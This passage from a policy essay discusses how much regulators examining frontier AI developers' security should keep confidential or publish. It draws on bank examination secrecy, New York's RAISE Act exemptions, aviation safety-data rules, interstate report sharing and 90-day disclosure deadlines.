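American bank examinations are unusually secret. An examination report belongs to the regulator, and a bank may not publish it, or the rating in it, without permission. The same rule would prevent the four unaffected developers in the earlier example from telling customers that they had passed. The federal Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, also exempts reports on the examination of financial institutions. AI developers are not financial institutions, so a federal agency examining them would have to rely on other exemptions, chiefly the one for confidential business information.

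New York's RAISE Act exempts only two kinds of filing from the state's public-records law: reports of critical safety incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk from developers' internal use of models. The office must also limit access to the assessments to authorized staff. The exemption for assessments cites section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error.

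The larger problem is that answers to a security questionnaire are neither kind of filing. If DIGIT required them through a new rule, it could not exempt them from disclosure by rule, because New York's public-records law recognises only its own exemptions and those in other statutes. The existing exemptions cover trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger the security of computer systems. They would probably protect most of the answers, but DIGIT would have to defend each refusal to release them. The legislature could remove the doubt by adding a line to the Act that exempts the answers.

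From January 2028, DIGIT must also produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about critical safety incidents. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity or trade secrets. Theft of weights counts as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured, so a year with any such theft will probably have only one, and newspapers will probably have already named the company.

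Aviation law offers a better model. Under *§ 44735* of the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, the Federal Aviation Administration may not disclose safety information that people submit voluntarily. Title 49 extends this limit to any other federal agency that receives the information. It also defines "de-identified" data as data without anything likely to establish who submitted it. Applied to six AI developers, that test would rule out publishing most counts of their answers.

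Regulators will want to share what they collect, so it matters whether the information stays confidential once shared. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT pass incident reports and internal-risk summaries to other government bodies after considering factors such as the severity of an incident, and directs it to consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. A report that DIGIT passes on stays exempt from New York's public-records law. But New York cannot exempt a copy held by a California agency from California's law, so DIGIT would need to find out how another state treats a document before sending it there.

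*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these confidential reports through an existing financial-regulatory platform. Narayan points out that without this exchange, other states would know little about some of the largest risks, because developers often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. California and Illinois are the obvious first partners because they have similar laws.

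A platform that regulators already use is quicker to set up than a new one and much safer than email. But it would also give more people access to the reports, and an intruder who got into it could read them without breaking into DIGIT. The case for sharing incident reports this way is fairly good, because another state may have to act on them within days. The case for sharing answers to a security questionnaire is much weaker, because California can learn most of what it needs from a short statement of whether a developer meets the minimum in each area, and it can send its own staff to read the rest in New York.

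### How much to publish

Taylor Reynolds, one of SCRAM's developers, told MIT News that companies' reluctance to share details of attacks was "a really nice gift" to cybercriminals, because the same attacks keep working. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) similarly argues that one federal office should count the harm from cyberattacks and publish the figures. Unless the examiner publishes its results, outsiders also cannot judge whether it did its job. New York's new research centre at Binghamton already has this difficulty. It will have more than 80 scientists, but they can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

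National statistics on cyberattacks can inform the public without exposing anyone because they cover thousands of victims, but a report on six developers cannot. The details a scientist would need to check the examiner's work are often details that a thief would want too.

The main argument for keeping answers secret is that it encourages firms to be candid. Weitzner's slides quote an earlier finding on critical infrastructure that private companies will not take part candidly without assurances of confidentiality. According to the same finding, the public should know the general state of security.

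Secrecy, though, hides failings from customers and legislators more reliably than from a capable state, which may find them by probing the developer or by reading the regulator's email, as happened at the OCC. It also removes much of the pressure to fix them, and an examiner that has to work with the same six firms every year may be reluctant to insist on fixes. An examiner with legal powers depends less on the firms' goodwill, so it can publish more than one that relies on volunteers.

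A deadline for disclosure can settle much of the disagreement. Security researchers who find a flaw in a product commonly give the manufacturer a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix it before they publish. An examiner could do the same with a weakness it finds at a developer, allowing longer where the fix needs new hardware. Once the developer has fixed the weakness, the examiner can describe it without naming the developer. If the developer misses the deadline without good reason, the examiner can publish its name and the area of the weakness, such as "suppliers", but not the technical details. Attackers would learn something from that, so the examiner should first warn the developer and any agency that could help protect it.
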